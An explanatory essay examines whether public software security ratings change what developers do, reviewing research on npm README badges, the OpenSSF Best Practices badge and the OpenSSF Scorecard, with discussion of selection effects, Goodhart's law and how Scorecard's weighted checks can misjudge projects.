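# Do Public Security Scorecards Change What Developers Do?

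## What security scorecards are and how their effect can be measured

A security scorecard is a public rating of how carefully people make and maintain a piece of software. It may be a badge on the project's web page, a score out of ten, or a level in a ranked series. It is meant to let outsiders judge something they cannot easily check themselves. Car-safety stars and restaurant hygiene grades use the same idea, and campaigners and lawmakers have begun to apply it to companies that build AI. Supporters expect ratings to steer buyers towards careful developers and shame careless ones into improving, while sceptics expect them to create a lot of paperwork. The effect of ratings is hard to measure because careful developers tend to get good ratings whether or not the ratings change what anyone does.

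### How software is assembled

Most programmers build software partly from existing code, usually open-source packages that anyone may download and reuse. A package's maintainer, who is often unpaid, looks after it and decides what goes into it. A package user is a developer or company that builds the package into its own software. Users download packages from a registry, a public store that normally serves one programming language, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, Maven Central for Java or Crates.io for Rust. The npm registry alone held over 3.5 million packages in July 2025, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025).

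A dependency is a package that another piece of software needs in order to work, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) sampled 10,000 popular JavaScript projects on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. The median project had 11 direct dependencies and another 150 indirect ones. Companies also use open-source code. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit of 1,703 commercial codebases in which 96% contained it. Black Duck (2026), a firm that sells such audits, examined 947 codebases and reports that the average number of open-source components rose by 30% in a year. It also reports that 93% of the codebases contained components that had seen no development for two years.

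Many developers do not routinely review the code they depend on. *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 285 developers who work on widely used Rust packages, and only 24% said they always or often review the changes in a dependency before adding or updating it. Respondents cited the volume of code, a lack of time and company support, and trust that the community would catch anything bad, though some suspected that this trust was misplaced. Reviewing the public source code would not always be enough, either. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) found that 20.1% of the package updates it examined contained at least one file that could not be traced to the package's public source.

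A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software they already trust and install. In March 2024, for instance, malicious changes to xz-utils, a data-compression library that many Linux systems include, opened a back door affecting SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote servers.

### Badges, scores and ladders

A user with 160 packages to assess needs something quicker to check than the code. Economists call this a signal, an easily seen feature meant to indicate a quality that is hard to see. Software has three common kinds of signal.

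A badge is a yes-or-no mark, such as the Best Practices badge for projects that follow a list of security-minded practices. A numerical score rates a project on a scale. The best known is the OpenSSF Scorecard, which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, launched in November 2020. A program inspects a project's public repository, scores it from 0 to 10 on each of 18 checks, and combines the results into an overall score (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022, *OpenSSF Scorecard*). One of the checks is whether the project holds the Best Practices badge. A ladder arranges requirements in levels, each harder than the last. One example is SLSA (Supply chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which rates how well a package's build process resists tampering.

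A scorecard's form affects developers' incentives. A badge gives a project no reason to do more once it has passed. A score rewards every extra step, but it also lets a project make up for a serious weakness with several trivial strengths. A ladder makes the next step obvious, but its usefulness depends on how well its designers ordered the steps.

### Two routes to safer software

Much of the theory of how public ratings change behaviour comes from medicine, where governments have published hospital ratings for decades. *Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) distinguishes two routes to improvement. Patients, or whoever chooses on their behalf, can use the measurements to pick better providers, and providers can use them to improve their own care.

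In software, the user route works when package users choose better-rated packages, which makes their products safer even if maintainers change nothing. The maintainer route works when maintainers improve their practices to earn a better rating. Fear of losing users can give maintainers a reason to improve, but they can also do so without that pressure.

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes a Wisconsin experiment in which Judith Hibbard and colleagues ranked one group of hospitals in a report that went to newspapers and libraries, gave a second group's managers a private report, and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups, although market shares did not change. Managers of hospitals with poor results had acted to protect their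 reputation, a motive that *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) treats as a third pathway. In software, this pathway fits within the maintainer route, because the maintainer improves when other people can see the rating, even if no users leave.

Both routes depend on a series of steps, which Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) call an "action cycle" in *Targeting Transparency*. They find that many disclosure policies fail somewhere along it. For a software rating to work, people must see it, understand it, believe it and act on it, and it must track real security. If seven users in ten get past each of the four human steps (an invented figure), about 24 in 100 complete them all, and their choice still does no good if the rating measures the wrong thing.

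Real ratings have failed at each of these points. Scotland published comparative figures on hospital outcomes for years, but hospital staff rarely used them because the reports got little publicity and doctors had good reason to doubt the data. People can also read a number without understanding it as a bad sign. *Effect of Publicly Reporting Performance Data of Medicine Use on Injection Use* gives the example of patients who like injections, who will not hold a high injection rate against a doctor even when it is displayed prominently on a notice board. Berwick and colleagues attributed failures to act to a lack of skill, knowledge and motivation among the people choosing, and a lack of capacity among the organisations that ought to improve. Similarly, a maintainer with one free evening a week may see, understand and believe a bad score but still not act on it.

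Following common security advice does not always make a project safer, though the link to real security is the easiest to take for granted. Many security specialists recommend "pinning", which means fixing the exact version of each dependency so that a malicious update cannot arrive automatically. In a simulation of npm by He and colleagues, pinning direct dependencies increased exposure to malicious updates for projects with about 500 or more dependencies in total, because of the way npm decides which versions to install. The Scorecard also checks for pinning, but it looks at build scripts and similar files, not at the npm dependency lists in the simulation, so the result is not evidence against that check.

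### Box-ticking and Goodhart's law

Box-ticking means meeting a measured criterion without improving the quality it stands for. Some criteria make this easy. When Zahan and colleagues examined the Scorecard in 2022, its security-policy check looked for a file named SECURITY.md. Adding one takes a minute, and the check could not detect whether anyone answered vulnerability reports. Empty repositories scored 10 out of 10 on the check for dangerous automated workflows because they had no workflows.

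The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once a central bank tries to use them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on university audits, *‘Improving ratings’*. McIntyre (2000) traces her version to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

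English ambulance services are an example of how the effect of public ratings can be measured. The government wanted crews to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and from 2002 it included that target in public star ratings that could lead to a chief executive losing their job. Three ambulance services had met the target the year before, and 26 of 31 met it by 2004–05. While the ratings were still running, inspectors plotted the response times. In some services they found suspiciously many arrivals recorded at exactly eight minutes and too few just after, and in around a third of services staff had "corrected" times by hand. The share of less urgent calls reached within eight minutes, which did not count towards the ratings, barely changed.

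Most of the improvement in speed was probably real. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections added at most 6% to a service's figures, while reported performance had improved by up to 20%. It is less clear how many lives this saved, partly because each service decided for itself which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls that did varied fivefold between services.

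Goodhart's law is a tendency that depends on certain conditions, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives one of them mathematically. If very large discrepancies between the measure and the true goal are common enough (a "long-tailed" distribution), pushing hard on the measure can become useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or actively harmful to it (the strong form). For a scorecard, the discrepancy is roughly the number of points a project can gain without any security work. If that is half a point out of ten, high scorers are mostly careful projects, but if it is eight points, the highest scores will go mostly to people who are good at raising scores.

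### Why a correlation is not an effect

Projects with a security badge could have fewer incidents even if the badge has no effect, because careful maintainers may be more likely to get one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 of 1,000 packages have careful maintainers and 600 have hurried ones. Each year, 5% of the careful packages and 20% of the hurried ones have a serious incident, whether or not they have a badge. If 80% of the careful packages and 10% of the hurried ones have a badge, about 7% of badged packages will have a serious incident each year, compared with 18% of the others.

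| Invented packages | Number | Incidents in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with badge | 320 | 16 | 5% |
| Careful, no badge | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Hurried, with badge | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Hurried, no badge | 540 | 108 | 20% |
| All with badge | 380 | 28 | 7.4% |
| All without badge | 620 | 112 | 18.1% |

Badged packages have well under half the incident rate of other packages, but the badge has not prevented any incidents. The difference is a selection effect, meaning that it exists because careful projects choose to be rated rather than because the rating changed them.

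The correlation is still useful to package users. Anyone who picks a badged package from this table faces a 7.4% risk instead of 18.1%, which is how the user route is meant to work. But users might reward badges so strongly that hurried maintainers want them too. If 80% of the hurried packages also had badges, and their maintainers worked as before, the risk would be 14% with or without a badge, and the badge would no longer help users choose safer packages.

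### What each kind of study can show

Researchers have several ways to separate the effect of a rating from the kind of project that seeks one, and each leaves something open.

A before-and-after comparison follows the same projects across the date on which they got their rating. It gives the right answer in the invented example, because the badged packages had a 7.4% rate the year before as well. It fails when something else changes at the same time. If a free scanning tool came out that year and cut everyone's risk by a quarter, the badged packages would drop to 5.5%, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the drop to the badge. Tracking unbadged packages over the same period would reveal the mistake, since their risk would fall by a quarter too. The analyst would still have to choose a scale carefully. The unbadged packages would improve more in percentage points because they started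 from a higher rate, and a careless analyst could conclude that badges do harm. A comparison group also doesn't help with a project that earned its badge in the month a security-minded newcomer joined, because the newcomer caused both the badge and the improvement.

Matching pairs each badged project with an unbadged one of similar size, age and popularity. If researchers could also match on carefulness, the gap in the table would disappear. They usually cannot, because matching removes only measured differences and nobody records carefulness.

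A quasi-experiment tests for cause and effect without assigning subjects at random, typically by comparing places where the rules differ for reasons unrelated to the projects. Schorlemmer and colleagues compared package registries with different policies on digital signatures, and stated their assumption that maintainers behave similarly across registries. The comparison depends on that assumption, but Java developers and people who publish machine-learning models may differ in more than the rules they face. The ambulance case is also a quasi-experiment, because Wales and Scotland adopted the same eight-minute target without the star ratings, and both stayed below 60%. This is good evidence that England's system sped up responses, but it cannot separate the effect of public embarrassment from that of the threat to chief executives' jobs, as Bevan and Hamblin concede about the star ratings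 generally.

A randomised experiment assigns the treatment by chance, so both groups get roughly equal shares of careful and hurried projects and are also roughly balanced on traits nobody thought to measure. This is the best protection against selection effects, and the choice of method seems to matter. Nine of the studies that Prang and colleagues reviewed looked mainly at whether ratings changed which doctor or hospital people chose. Of the four that used random assignment, two found no effect and two found effects on some measures but not others. Of the five that did not, three reported a benefit. Nine studies of different treatments in different countries cannot prove that weaker designs overstate the effect of ratings, but selection effects would produce this pattern.

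Researchers can't force randomly chosen maintainers to earn a badge, but they can randomly choose whom to invite or help to earn one. This is called an encouragement design, and it measures the effect of the invitation more directly than the effect of the badge. One of the four randomised studies, in Michigan, used this design with reports on family doctors. People who were encouraged to use the reports chose doctors with better patient-satisfaction scores, but not better clinical quality.

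An experiment also needs about 6,700 packages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4% in the share of packages with an incident each year. Because packages depend on one another, a fix in one group can protect projects in the other and obscure the difference. Most researchers therefore use an outcome they can observe sooner, often the score itself. Such an experiment can show that maintainers respond to scores, but it can't detect box-ticking. For ambulances, Bevan and Hamblin backed a second measure that crews could not improve by adjusting a clock, which was how many cardiac-arrest patients regained a heartbeat. The nearest equivalent for a package is the number of serious flaws that outsiders find in it, provided they look equally hard at packages with good and bad scores.

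## Badges on project pages

Most open-source projects have a README file as their front page, and many maintainers put a row of small images called badges at the top of it. A green badge may show that the latest build succeeded, and another may give the licence or link to a chat room. Some badges come from outside services that run a check on the project and update the image when the result changes. Maintainers choose whether to show a badge, and enough of them do that researchers can compare packages with and without one.

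Trockman, Zhou and colleagues examined 294,941 npm packages for their 2018 paper, *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, and found at least one badge on 46% of them. They counted 88 kinds of badge. One, the build-status badge of the service Travis CI, appeared on 31.5% of packages. Their data stop in July 2017, and several of the services behind the badges have since closed or changed, so the study is a better guide to how maintainers behave around badges than to which badges users see today.

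### Assessment signals and conventional signals

Trockman and colleagues start from signalling theory, whose classic example in economics is the university degree. Employers cannot observe a job applicant's ability, but they can check for a degree. The degree signals ability because able people find it easier to earn. If anyone could get one without effort, everyone would have one and employers would learn nothing from it.

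An assessment signal is hard to produce without having the quality it stands for, while a conventional signal means something only because people agree that it does. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (Calefato, Quaranta and Lanubile, 2023) compares lifting a heavy weight, an assessment signal of strength, with wearing a gym T-shirt, a conventional signal because a weak person can buy one. A test-coverage badge is an assessment signal, since a service works out how much of the code the project's tests run. A "PRs welcome" badge is conventional, and its owner only has to add one line of text to display it. Trockman and colleagues also classify badges that look up easily found facts, such as the latest version number, as conventional.

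The value of an assessment signal depends on the quality of its test. A passing build means that the project's existing tests did not fail, so a project with one trivial test can show the same green badge as a project with a thousand. Trockman and colleagues also recorded only whether a badge was present, not whether it was red or green.

They also surveyed developers of the 10,000 most popular packages, and 89 of the 580 invited replied. Among 32 maintainers, 88% agreed that badges indicate a project's quality. Among 57 occasional contributors, 53% agreed, and 61% said badges did not influence their decision to contribute. The samples are small, and the true share of contributors who agree could plausibly be from 40% to 65%, but the gap between the groups is still too wide to put down to chance. Maintainers seem to have more faith in badges than the people who look at them do. That is discouraging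 for the user route, although contributors are choosing where to help, not what to install.

### Fresher dependencies

Services such as David compare a package's dependencies with the newest releases and display the result as a badge. Trockman and colleagues calculated their own "freshness" score for every package. A dependency got one point for each small fix it lagged behind, five for each minor version and 20 for each major version, and the package's score was the average over its direct dependencies. Of the packages with dependencies, 37% scored zero, meaning that all their direct dependencies were up to date.

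In the first analysis, a simple correlation, packages with a dependency-manager badge had slightly fresher dependencies than packages without one. Packages with a purely informational badge did too, and that gap was, if anything, a little larger. In a random pair of packages, one with the informational badge and one without, the badged package is only about 12 percentage points more likely than the other to have the fresher dependencies.

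The researchers then tested whether a badge adds anything to what an outsider can already see. They built a statistical model that predicted whether a package was fully up to date from its stars, contributors, dependencies, dependents (the packages that rely on it) and time since the last update, then added badges to it. The odds of being up to date were 27% higher with a dependency-manager badge, which would raise a package's chance from 37% to about 43%. The paper reports 17% higher odds for informational badges, though its printed coefficient, 0.11, implies about 12%. Adding badges raised the share of variation the model explained only from 17.3% to 17.4%. That gain is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but it is too small to help someone choosing a package, who would learn more from the date of the last update.

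In the final step, the researchers tracked 1,761 packages for nine months before and after their first badge. They projected the earlier trend forward and looked for a sudden break in the month when the badge went up. Freshness improved by a factor of about 2.5, then decayed. The reported coefficients imply that scores worsened by about 15% a month after an ordinary badge, fast enough to cancel the gain in about seven months. After a dependency-manager badge, the decay was about 80% slower, so the gain might last two years or more, though the data cover only nine months after the badge.

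The model fits one jump for all badges and lets only the decay differ between them, so the figure of 2.5 describes the jump around the arrival of any badge, including one unrelated to dependencies. The researchers report similar results for the number of known vulnerabilities, their closest measure of security, but they left out the figures for lack of space.

### Tests, downloads and support

They repeated the exercise for other qualities that maintainers said they wanted to signal, such as whether outsiders' pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can accept or decline) included tests.

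| Quality | Variation explained without badges | With badges | Change around the first badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies all up to date | 17.3% | 17.4% | Freshness 2.5 times better, then decay |
| Any tests at all | 4.4% | 22.6% | Not measured |
| Size of the test suite | 78.2% | 78.4% | Small rise, no lasting change |
| Pull requests that include tests | 12.9% | 14.2% | 23% rise, then slow decay |
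| Monthly downloads | 66% | 86% | 33% rise, then slow decline |
| Time taken to close issues | 21.2% | 21.3% | No effect |

Quality-assurance badges were by far the most informative, as a sign that a package had tests. The researchers found no test code in 39.3% of packages overall, but 93.5% of packages with a quality-assurance badge had some. The theory predicts this, but it is also close to a tautology, because many of the services behind these badges exist to run a project's tests. The badge was a much weaker sign of how thorough the tests were. Among packages with tests, those with a badge had test suites about 18% larger. When a package with existing tests added its first badge, the suite grew a little and then continued as before.

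The result for pull requests is the best evidence that a badge itself can change behaviour. One maintainer said that contributors add tests to avoid lowering the displayed coverage percentage, and the rise faded slightly more slowly when the project showed a coverage badge. But maintainers who care enough to display coverage may also ask for tests. The researchers could also see only that a pull request touched test files, so a test written only to raise the percentage counts the same as one that catches a bug, a risk that Trockman and colleagues point out.

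Adjusted for npm's general growth, package downloads rose by a third on average when the first badge appeared. Among already popular packages, those with a quality-assurance badge had about 2.2 times the downloads of comparable packages without one, while for less popular packages the difference was marginal. Badges may attract users, but it is equally possible that maintainers tidy the project page in the month of a big release, when downloads would have risen anyway. Past about five badges, popular packages tended to have fewer downloads, and some surveyed developers said that a long row of badges looks like trying too hard.

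Projects with support badges, most of which invite users to a chat room, took about 30% longer to close issues, after controls for how many issues they received. The researchers suspect that the chat rooms handled many requests that the issue tracker never recorded.

### The badge or the practice behind it

A maintainer who puts up a David badge has usually just started using David, which would flag old dependencies even if nobody else saw the badge. A study that detects the tool by its badge therefore cannot separate the effects of the two. Trockman and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to address it for one tool, Travis CI, which leaves a configuration file in the repository whether or not the project shows the badge. In preliminary tests, adopting Travis CI had effects similar to those they had seen for badges, and the badge seemed to amplify them slightly. If that holds, most of the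 benefit comes from using the tool, and displaying the badge adds a little.

Packages with an informational badge showing their version number had fresher dependencies, though such a badge gives nobody a reason to update a dependency. The researchers guess at another explanation, that maintainers add badges during a general clean-up. The timing fits this. Two-thirds of packages with badges had several kinds, and 82% of those added them within 24 hours. Only 13% of packages changed any badge more than 15 days after the first. This looks like somebody updating what is old, fixing the tests and tidying the README in one short period, then leaving the project alone.

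Because maintainers choose when to add a badge, a clean-up of this kind would produce the sharp jump that looks like the study's strongest evidence. It doesn't as easily explain the slower decay after a dependency-manager badge, since the effects of a one-time clean-up should fade at the same rate whichever badge the maintainer added. The slower decay could come from the tool's continued reminders or from more diligent maintainers choosing that tool.

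A year earlier, in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, Mirhosseini and Parnin compared the David badge with Greenkeeper. Greenkeeper was a bot that opened a pull request whenever a dependency had a new version, so the maintainer only had to check the change and accept it. They studied 7,470 JavaScript projects, of which 3,619 used the badge, 2,578 used the bot and 1,273 used neither.

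| Average per group | Bot | Badge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 3.56 | 3.11 | 2.26 |
| Downgrades | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| Days between updates | 85 | 113 | 114 |
| Stars | 360 | 337 | 186 |

Mirhosseini and Parnin report that, on average, projects with the bot upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool, and projects with the badge 1.4 times as often. But badge projects went only one day less between updates than projects with neither tool. A group that has made more updates at the same intervals has probably been updating for longer, so the 1.4 may reflect how long the projects had existed more than how keen they were to update. The versions in use suggest the same. For lodash, a popular library of utility functions, 31.3% of badge projects and 29.5% of projects with neither tool were on major version 4, against 50.4% of bot projects.

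Mirhosseini and Parnin warn that experienced developers may be more likely both to choose such tools and to upgrade. Projects with neither tool were also much less popular, measured by stars. Comparing the bot with the badge is fairer because those two groups had similar numbers of stars and commits, and projects with the bot upgraded clearly faster. The bot does most of the work of an upgrade, while a badge only shows that one is due, so the bot is more useful to maintainers with little time.

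The bot had drawbacks, though. Maintainers accepted only about a third of its pull requests, and its users had to reverse more upgrades. In the accompanying survey, 54% of developers preferred a passive notice such as a badge or dashboard. One developer complained that these tools create an artificial urgency to "keep things green", which is a mild form of box-ticking.

Badges might also influence people who look at other projects' pages. *Heard It through the Gitvine* (Lamba, Trockman and colleagues, 2020) used the dates when badges appeared to track how 12 quality-assurance tools spread across npm. Projects were more likely to adopt a tool when they had ties to projects that already used it, and the strongest ties were people who worked on both. A developer who works on both projects does not need a badge to hear about the tool, so the finding is better evidence for word of mouth than for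 badges.

GitHub ran something closer to an experiment in June 2022, when it began to award developers personal badges for their activity on the site. GitHub chose the date, so a maintainer's clean-up could not have caused the badges to appear. Calefato and colleagues followed more than 6,000 developers through that year, comparing those who had unlocked a badge with those who had not. Of the five types of badge they analysed, only the one that reflects a developer's popularity was a reliable sign of the quality it stood for. It was also the only one whose introduction had any effect, which was to bring its holders more followers. This is a weak test of badges as an incentive, because GitHub did not publish the rules for earning them and developers had little to aim at. Published rules also have a drawback. On the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, users edited far fewer posts once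 they had earned the badges for editing, according to earlier research that Calefato and colleagues cite.

### The OpenSSF Best Practices Badge

Each npm badge covers one practice, and few of them concern security. The OpenSSF Best Practices Badge covers security-minded development as a whole. It was called the CII Best Practices badge until December 2021, according to OpenSSF's *Best Practices Badge* page. The badge is free, and maintainers earn it by self-certification, meaning that nobody else checks their claims. They open an entry on a website and mark each criterion as met, unmet or not applicable.

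The OpenSSF Best Practices badge has three tiers, and a project must hold each one before it can earn the next. Passing has 67 criteria, silver 55 and gold 23, according to BSSw's *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge Program*. Of the 67 passing criteria, 43 are mandatory, 10 are normally required but allow justified exceptions, and 14 are suggestions that the maintainer only has to consider. Where the rules allow a "not applicable" answer, it counts as met. OpenSSF's *Criteria Discussion* describes passing as a set of practices that well-run projects typically follow already, and gold as out of reach for small or single-organisation projects. One reason is that a gold project must have a "bus factor" of at least two, meaning it could survive the sudden loss of any one person. The Scorecard's check for this badge gives a gold project the full ten points.

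Since February 2026, the same site has also supported the OSPS Baseline, a separate three-level checklist that sets minimum requirements according to a project's maturity (Wheeler, 2026, *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System*).

OpenSSF uses self-certification because, it says, nobody could pay outside assessors to examine millions of open-source projects. It accepts that some maintainers may make false claims but considers the risk small, because users can check the answers, OpenSSF can override false ones, and its software corrects some automatically. Self-certification also lets the badge cover things that a program cannot easily measure. For example, one criterion is that the project responds to vulnerability reports, which the Scorecard could not detect by searching for a SECURITY.md file.

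In signalling theory, though, most of the answers are conventional signals, and the burden falls on honest maintainers. They have to do the work if they fall short, while dishonest ones can just click "met". At the passing level, the main safeguard is that the answers are public. The higher tiers ask for more written justification and more links to evidence, which makes a false claim more work to write and easier to catch, provided that somebody checks.

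### Projects that start and do not pass

In May 2023, 1,019 of the programme's 5,735 registered projects (18%) had at least a passing badge. OpenSSF's annual report (2024) gives 1,544 passes among 7,680 participating projects, or 20%. In May 2026, David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation, who helps to run the programme, put participation at over 10,000. He first wrote that about 10% pass, the figure long given on OpenSSF's criteria page, but corrected it to about 20% the next day in *Best Practices Badge Project Graduation paperwork* (Wheeler, 2026). By the autumn the public list had 12,955 entries. If the 20% rate has held, roughly 2,600 of them have passed.

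Twenty consecutive entries in OpenSSF's *12955 Projects*, most of them dating from about March 2026, give some idea of how far projects get. By late September, seven were at 0% of the passing criteria, and several of those had no name. Another seven had met between 15% and 96% of the criteria. The other six had passed. Of those, one held gold, one was most of the way to silver, and four were no more than 15% of the way to silver. Twenty entries are too few to estimate a rate for silver or gold, but most projects may well stop at the first tier, which is the one that earns the badge.

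The drop-off overstates how many real projects try and fail, because anyone can open an entry, and people do so out of curiosity as much as intent to earn a badge. OpenSSF's *12882 Projects*, a slightly earlier copy of the list, includes a cluster of entries at 13% to 15% with names like "software-supply-chain-security-hw-1", which are evidently students' homework. OpenSSF's *11539 Projects* lists a recipe website at 10%.

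Even so, the unfinished entries are mild evidence that some owners fill in the form truthfully even when that means not getting the badge. Two of the twenty stopped at 91% and 96% of the passing criteria, though their owners could have falsely claimed the remaining few in minutes.

Honest answers in the unfinished entries don't show that the people who passed were equally honest, because anyone willing to lie would have passed. Suppose that 1,000 projects start, 200 pass, and the other 800 answer honestly. The pass rate would be 20% whether all 200 answered honestly or half of them made up their last few answers.

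The pass rate also doesn't show whether the badge improved anything. OpenSSF describes the passing tier as mostly requiring what well-run projects already do, so there is a selection effect: a careful project can pass by writing down its existing habits. Projects that started a little short, such as the two at 91% and 96%, are more likely to improve. If those two pass next year, their repositories will show whether they changed the project or only their answers on the badge form, because a new test suite or a first fix for a reported vulnerability leaves a dated record.

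## The OpenSSF Scorecard and what a high score predicts

The Best Practices badge depends on maintainers filling in a form truthfully. Scorecard is a program that needs no form, and OpenSSF runs it every week on about a million of the projects that other software most depends on, whether or not their maintainers have heard of it. Scorecard is easier to study than a badge because careless projects get a score too, although careful ones still tend to score higher.

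### From 18 checks to one number

Each of Scorecard's 18 checks has a risk level, which sets its weight in the overall score. Scorecard's README currently lists them as follows.

| Risk level | Weight | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | Dangerous workflows |
| High | 7.5 | Binary files, branch protection, code review, dependency-update tool, maintained, signed releases, token permissions, known vulnerabilities |
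| Medium | 5 | Fuzzing, packaging, pinned dependencies, security policy, static analysis |
| Low | 2.5 | Automated tests, Best Practices badge, contributors from two or more organisations, licence |

A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test or publish the code. The token check covers how much these scripts are allowed to change. Branch protection is a set of GitHub settings that block changes to the main copy of the code unless they meet certain conditions, such as getting a review. Fuzzing feeds a program random input to make it fail, and static analysis scans code for likely flaws without running it.

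The overall score is an average of the check scores, weighted by risk and not by effort. If all 18 checks give a result, the weights add up to 105. A maintainer who adds a complete security policy moves that check from 0 to 10 and gains 5 × 10 / 105, or about 0.48 points. Starting to review every change moves the code-review check from 0 to 10 and adds 7.5 × 10 / 105, or about 0.71 points. The policy earns two-thirds as many points as code review, although writing it takes only an hour or two and reviews take up a second person's time for the life of the project.

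When a check does not apply, such as the check for dangerous workflows in a project that has no workflows, Scorecard records −1, meaning "inconclusive", and leaves that check out of both sums. It does the same when the program hits an internal error. This avoids lowering a project's score for checks that do not apply, but it also makes every remaining check count for more. For a small npm package with no workflows, no pull requests and no releases on GitHub, six checks are inconclusive and the remaining weights add up to 67.5. A security policy is then worth 0.74 points, and code review is worth 1.11.

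Two people can also get different scores for the same project. The weekly scan skips three checks (automated tests, contributors and the dependency-update tool) because they need too many requests to GitHub, while anyone who runs the program themselves gets all 18. The README's sample report shows an overall score of 7.9, but its individual results come to about 5.4 under the published weights, probably because the sample is left over from an older version.

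### What the total hides

Scorecard's developers do not want people to treat the total as a verdict. They write in the README that "every step of making our results is opinionated", that the checks produce false alarms and miss things, and that a project can reach the same total in several ways. Suppose one project never reviews its code, another has no security policy or licence, and both get full marks on every other check. They would each score 9.3, because code review has the same weight as the other two checks combined. Most users would consider the project without code review much riskier.

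In 2024 Schrock and Kaul, who work on Scorecard at Google, called the subjectivity of scoring a fundamental challenge. One change they described was to split the checks into "probes", each of which answers a narrow factual question, such as whether the owner has archived the repository. With these "structured results", a company can ignore the total score and set its own rule, such as not depending on any archived project. OpenSSF uses the same approach for its Baseline checklist.

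The other change was to let maintainers annotate their results. Schrock and Kaul wrote that it was hard to have accurate rules for over 1.2 million repositories, so maintainers would be able to correct a score and give a reason. They had not yet decided how a correction would affect the result. According to the current README, an annotation is only a note beside the check, and the command-line tool shows it only on request. A maintainer can therefore explain a bad score, but users who look only at the number won't see the explanation.

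### Most projects score low

The largest set of results comes from Zahan's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security*, which covers 145,817 npm repositories. Each repository holds one package that has at least one dependency and at least one other package depending on it. The median score was 2.0 out of 10, a score of 3 was enough to reach the top quarter, and no repository scored 10.

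Two studies of research software, the code scientists write for their work, found slightly higher scores. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) scored 3,248 repositories, most of which had passed a journal's peer review. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2026) scored 5,937 repositories and compared them with projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large, well-run open-source organisation.

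| Repositories | Number | Typical score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm packages | 145,817 | Median 2.0, mean 2.4 | Zahan |
| Research software | 3,248 | Mean 3.5 | Hegewald and Beyer |
| Research software | 5,937 | Median 2.9 | Kalu and colleagues |
| Apache projects | 2,575 | Median 3.9 | Kalu and colleagues |

OpenSSF guidance that Hegewald and Beyer cite sets 7 as the threshold for adequate security, but three-quarters of the Apache projects scored 5.1 or less. Either most of a respected foundation's software is inadequately protected, or the scale is too harsh to be a pass mark for ordinary projects, or both.

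In the npm data, only 14.1% of repositories had any branch protection, 24.2% showed any code review and 6.8% had a security policy. But 99.8% scored above zero for keeping binary files out of the repository, which most small projects do without trying.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the checks change. Hegewald and Beyer calculate an average of 4.82 for npm from data that Zahan and colleagues published in 2022, about twice the average in the dissertation. The two samples differ, but the scoring rules have also changed. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, explain that Scorecard used to give 10 out of 10 on three checks to a project with nothing to inspect, and now records −1. If the small npm package described above scores 2.0 today, adding back those three perfect scores, which have a combined weight of 22.5, would raise it to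 4.0. The check for known vulnerabilities has also become stricter, because it now covers a project's dependencies as well as its own code. Average scores could therefore fall sharply over these years even if security practice did not get worse.

### Where the checks misjudge a project

The code review check gives credit when someone other than the author approves a change, and it does not count reviews by bots. Hegewald and Beyer report that a single unreviewed change by a human costs seven of the check's ten points, and several cost all ten. A person who maintains a package alone cannot pass, so their total score can never exceed 9.3. The check also gives the same credit for a careful review as for an approval by a colleague who didn't read the change. Only 2% of Zahan's npm repositories got full marks.

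This complicates comparisons between kinds of maintainer. Kalu and colleagues found a median score of 2.7 for research software that one person maintains and 3.6 for software that a community or foundation runs. They attribute the low scores of individual maintainers to less frequent use of practices such as code review and branch protection. That description is probably right, but some of the gap reflects how many people a project has. This may still matter to users, since a project with one maintainer is more fragile, but the maintainer cannot raise that part of the score by being more diligent.

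*Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula for the "maintained" check. The check adds the commits (recorded changes to the code) from the last 90 days to core members' issue activity over the same period, divides the total by 12.9 (the number of weeks in 90 days), multiplies by ten and caps the result at 10. Thirteen commits are enough for full marks, even if all of them are spelling corrections made in one afternoon. A small library that has worked well for years and needs no changes gets 0, the same as one whose owner has lost interest.

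Tsakpinis and colleagues reconstructed three years of monthly scores for 4,010 repositories behind the most central PyPI packages, and about 66% of the scores were either 0 or 10. They then tested whether past activity could predict the score up to six months ahead, excluding projects that had stayed at 0 or 10 throughout. A standard machine-learning model predicted the exact score about 77% of the time and the right band (low, moderate or high) about 95% of the time. Always guessing the most common band would have been right 47% of the time.

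So a user who sees a high "maintained" score can reasonably expect the project to stay active for some months. However, the models may add little to the accuracy of the forecasts. Tsakpinis and colleagues did not compare them with simply assuming that next month's score will equal this month's. That assumption would probably also predict well, because the score uses a 90-day window, and two-thirds of the period covered by next month's score has already passed.

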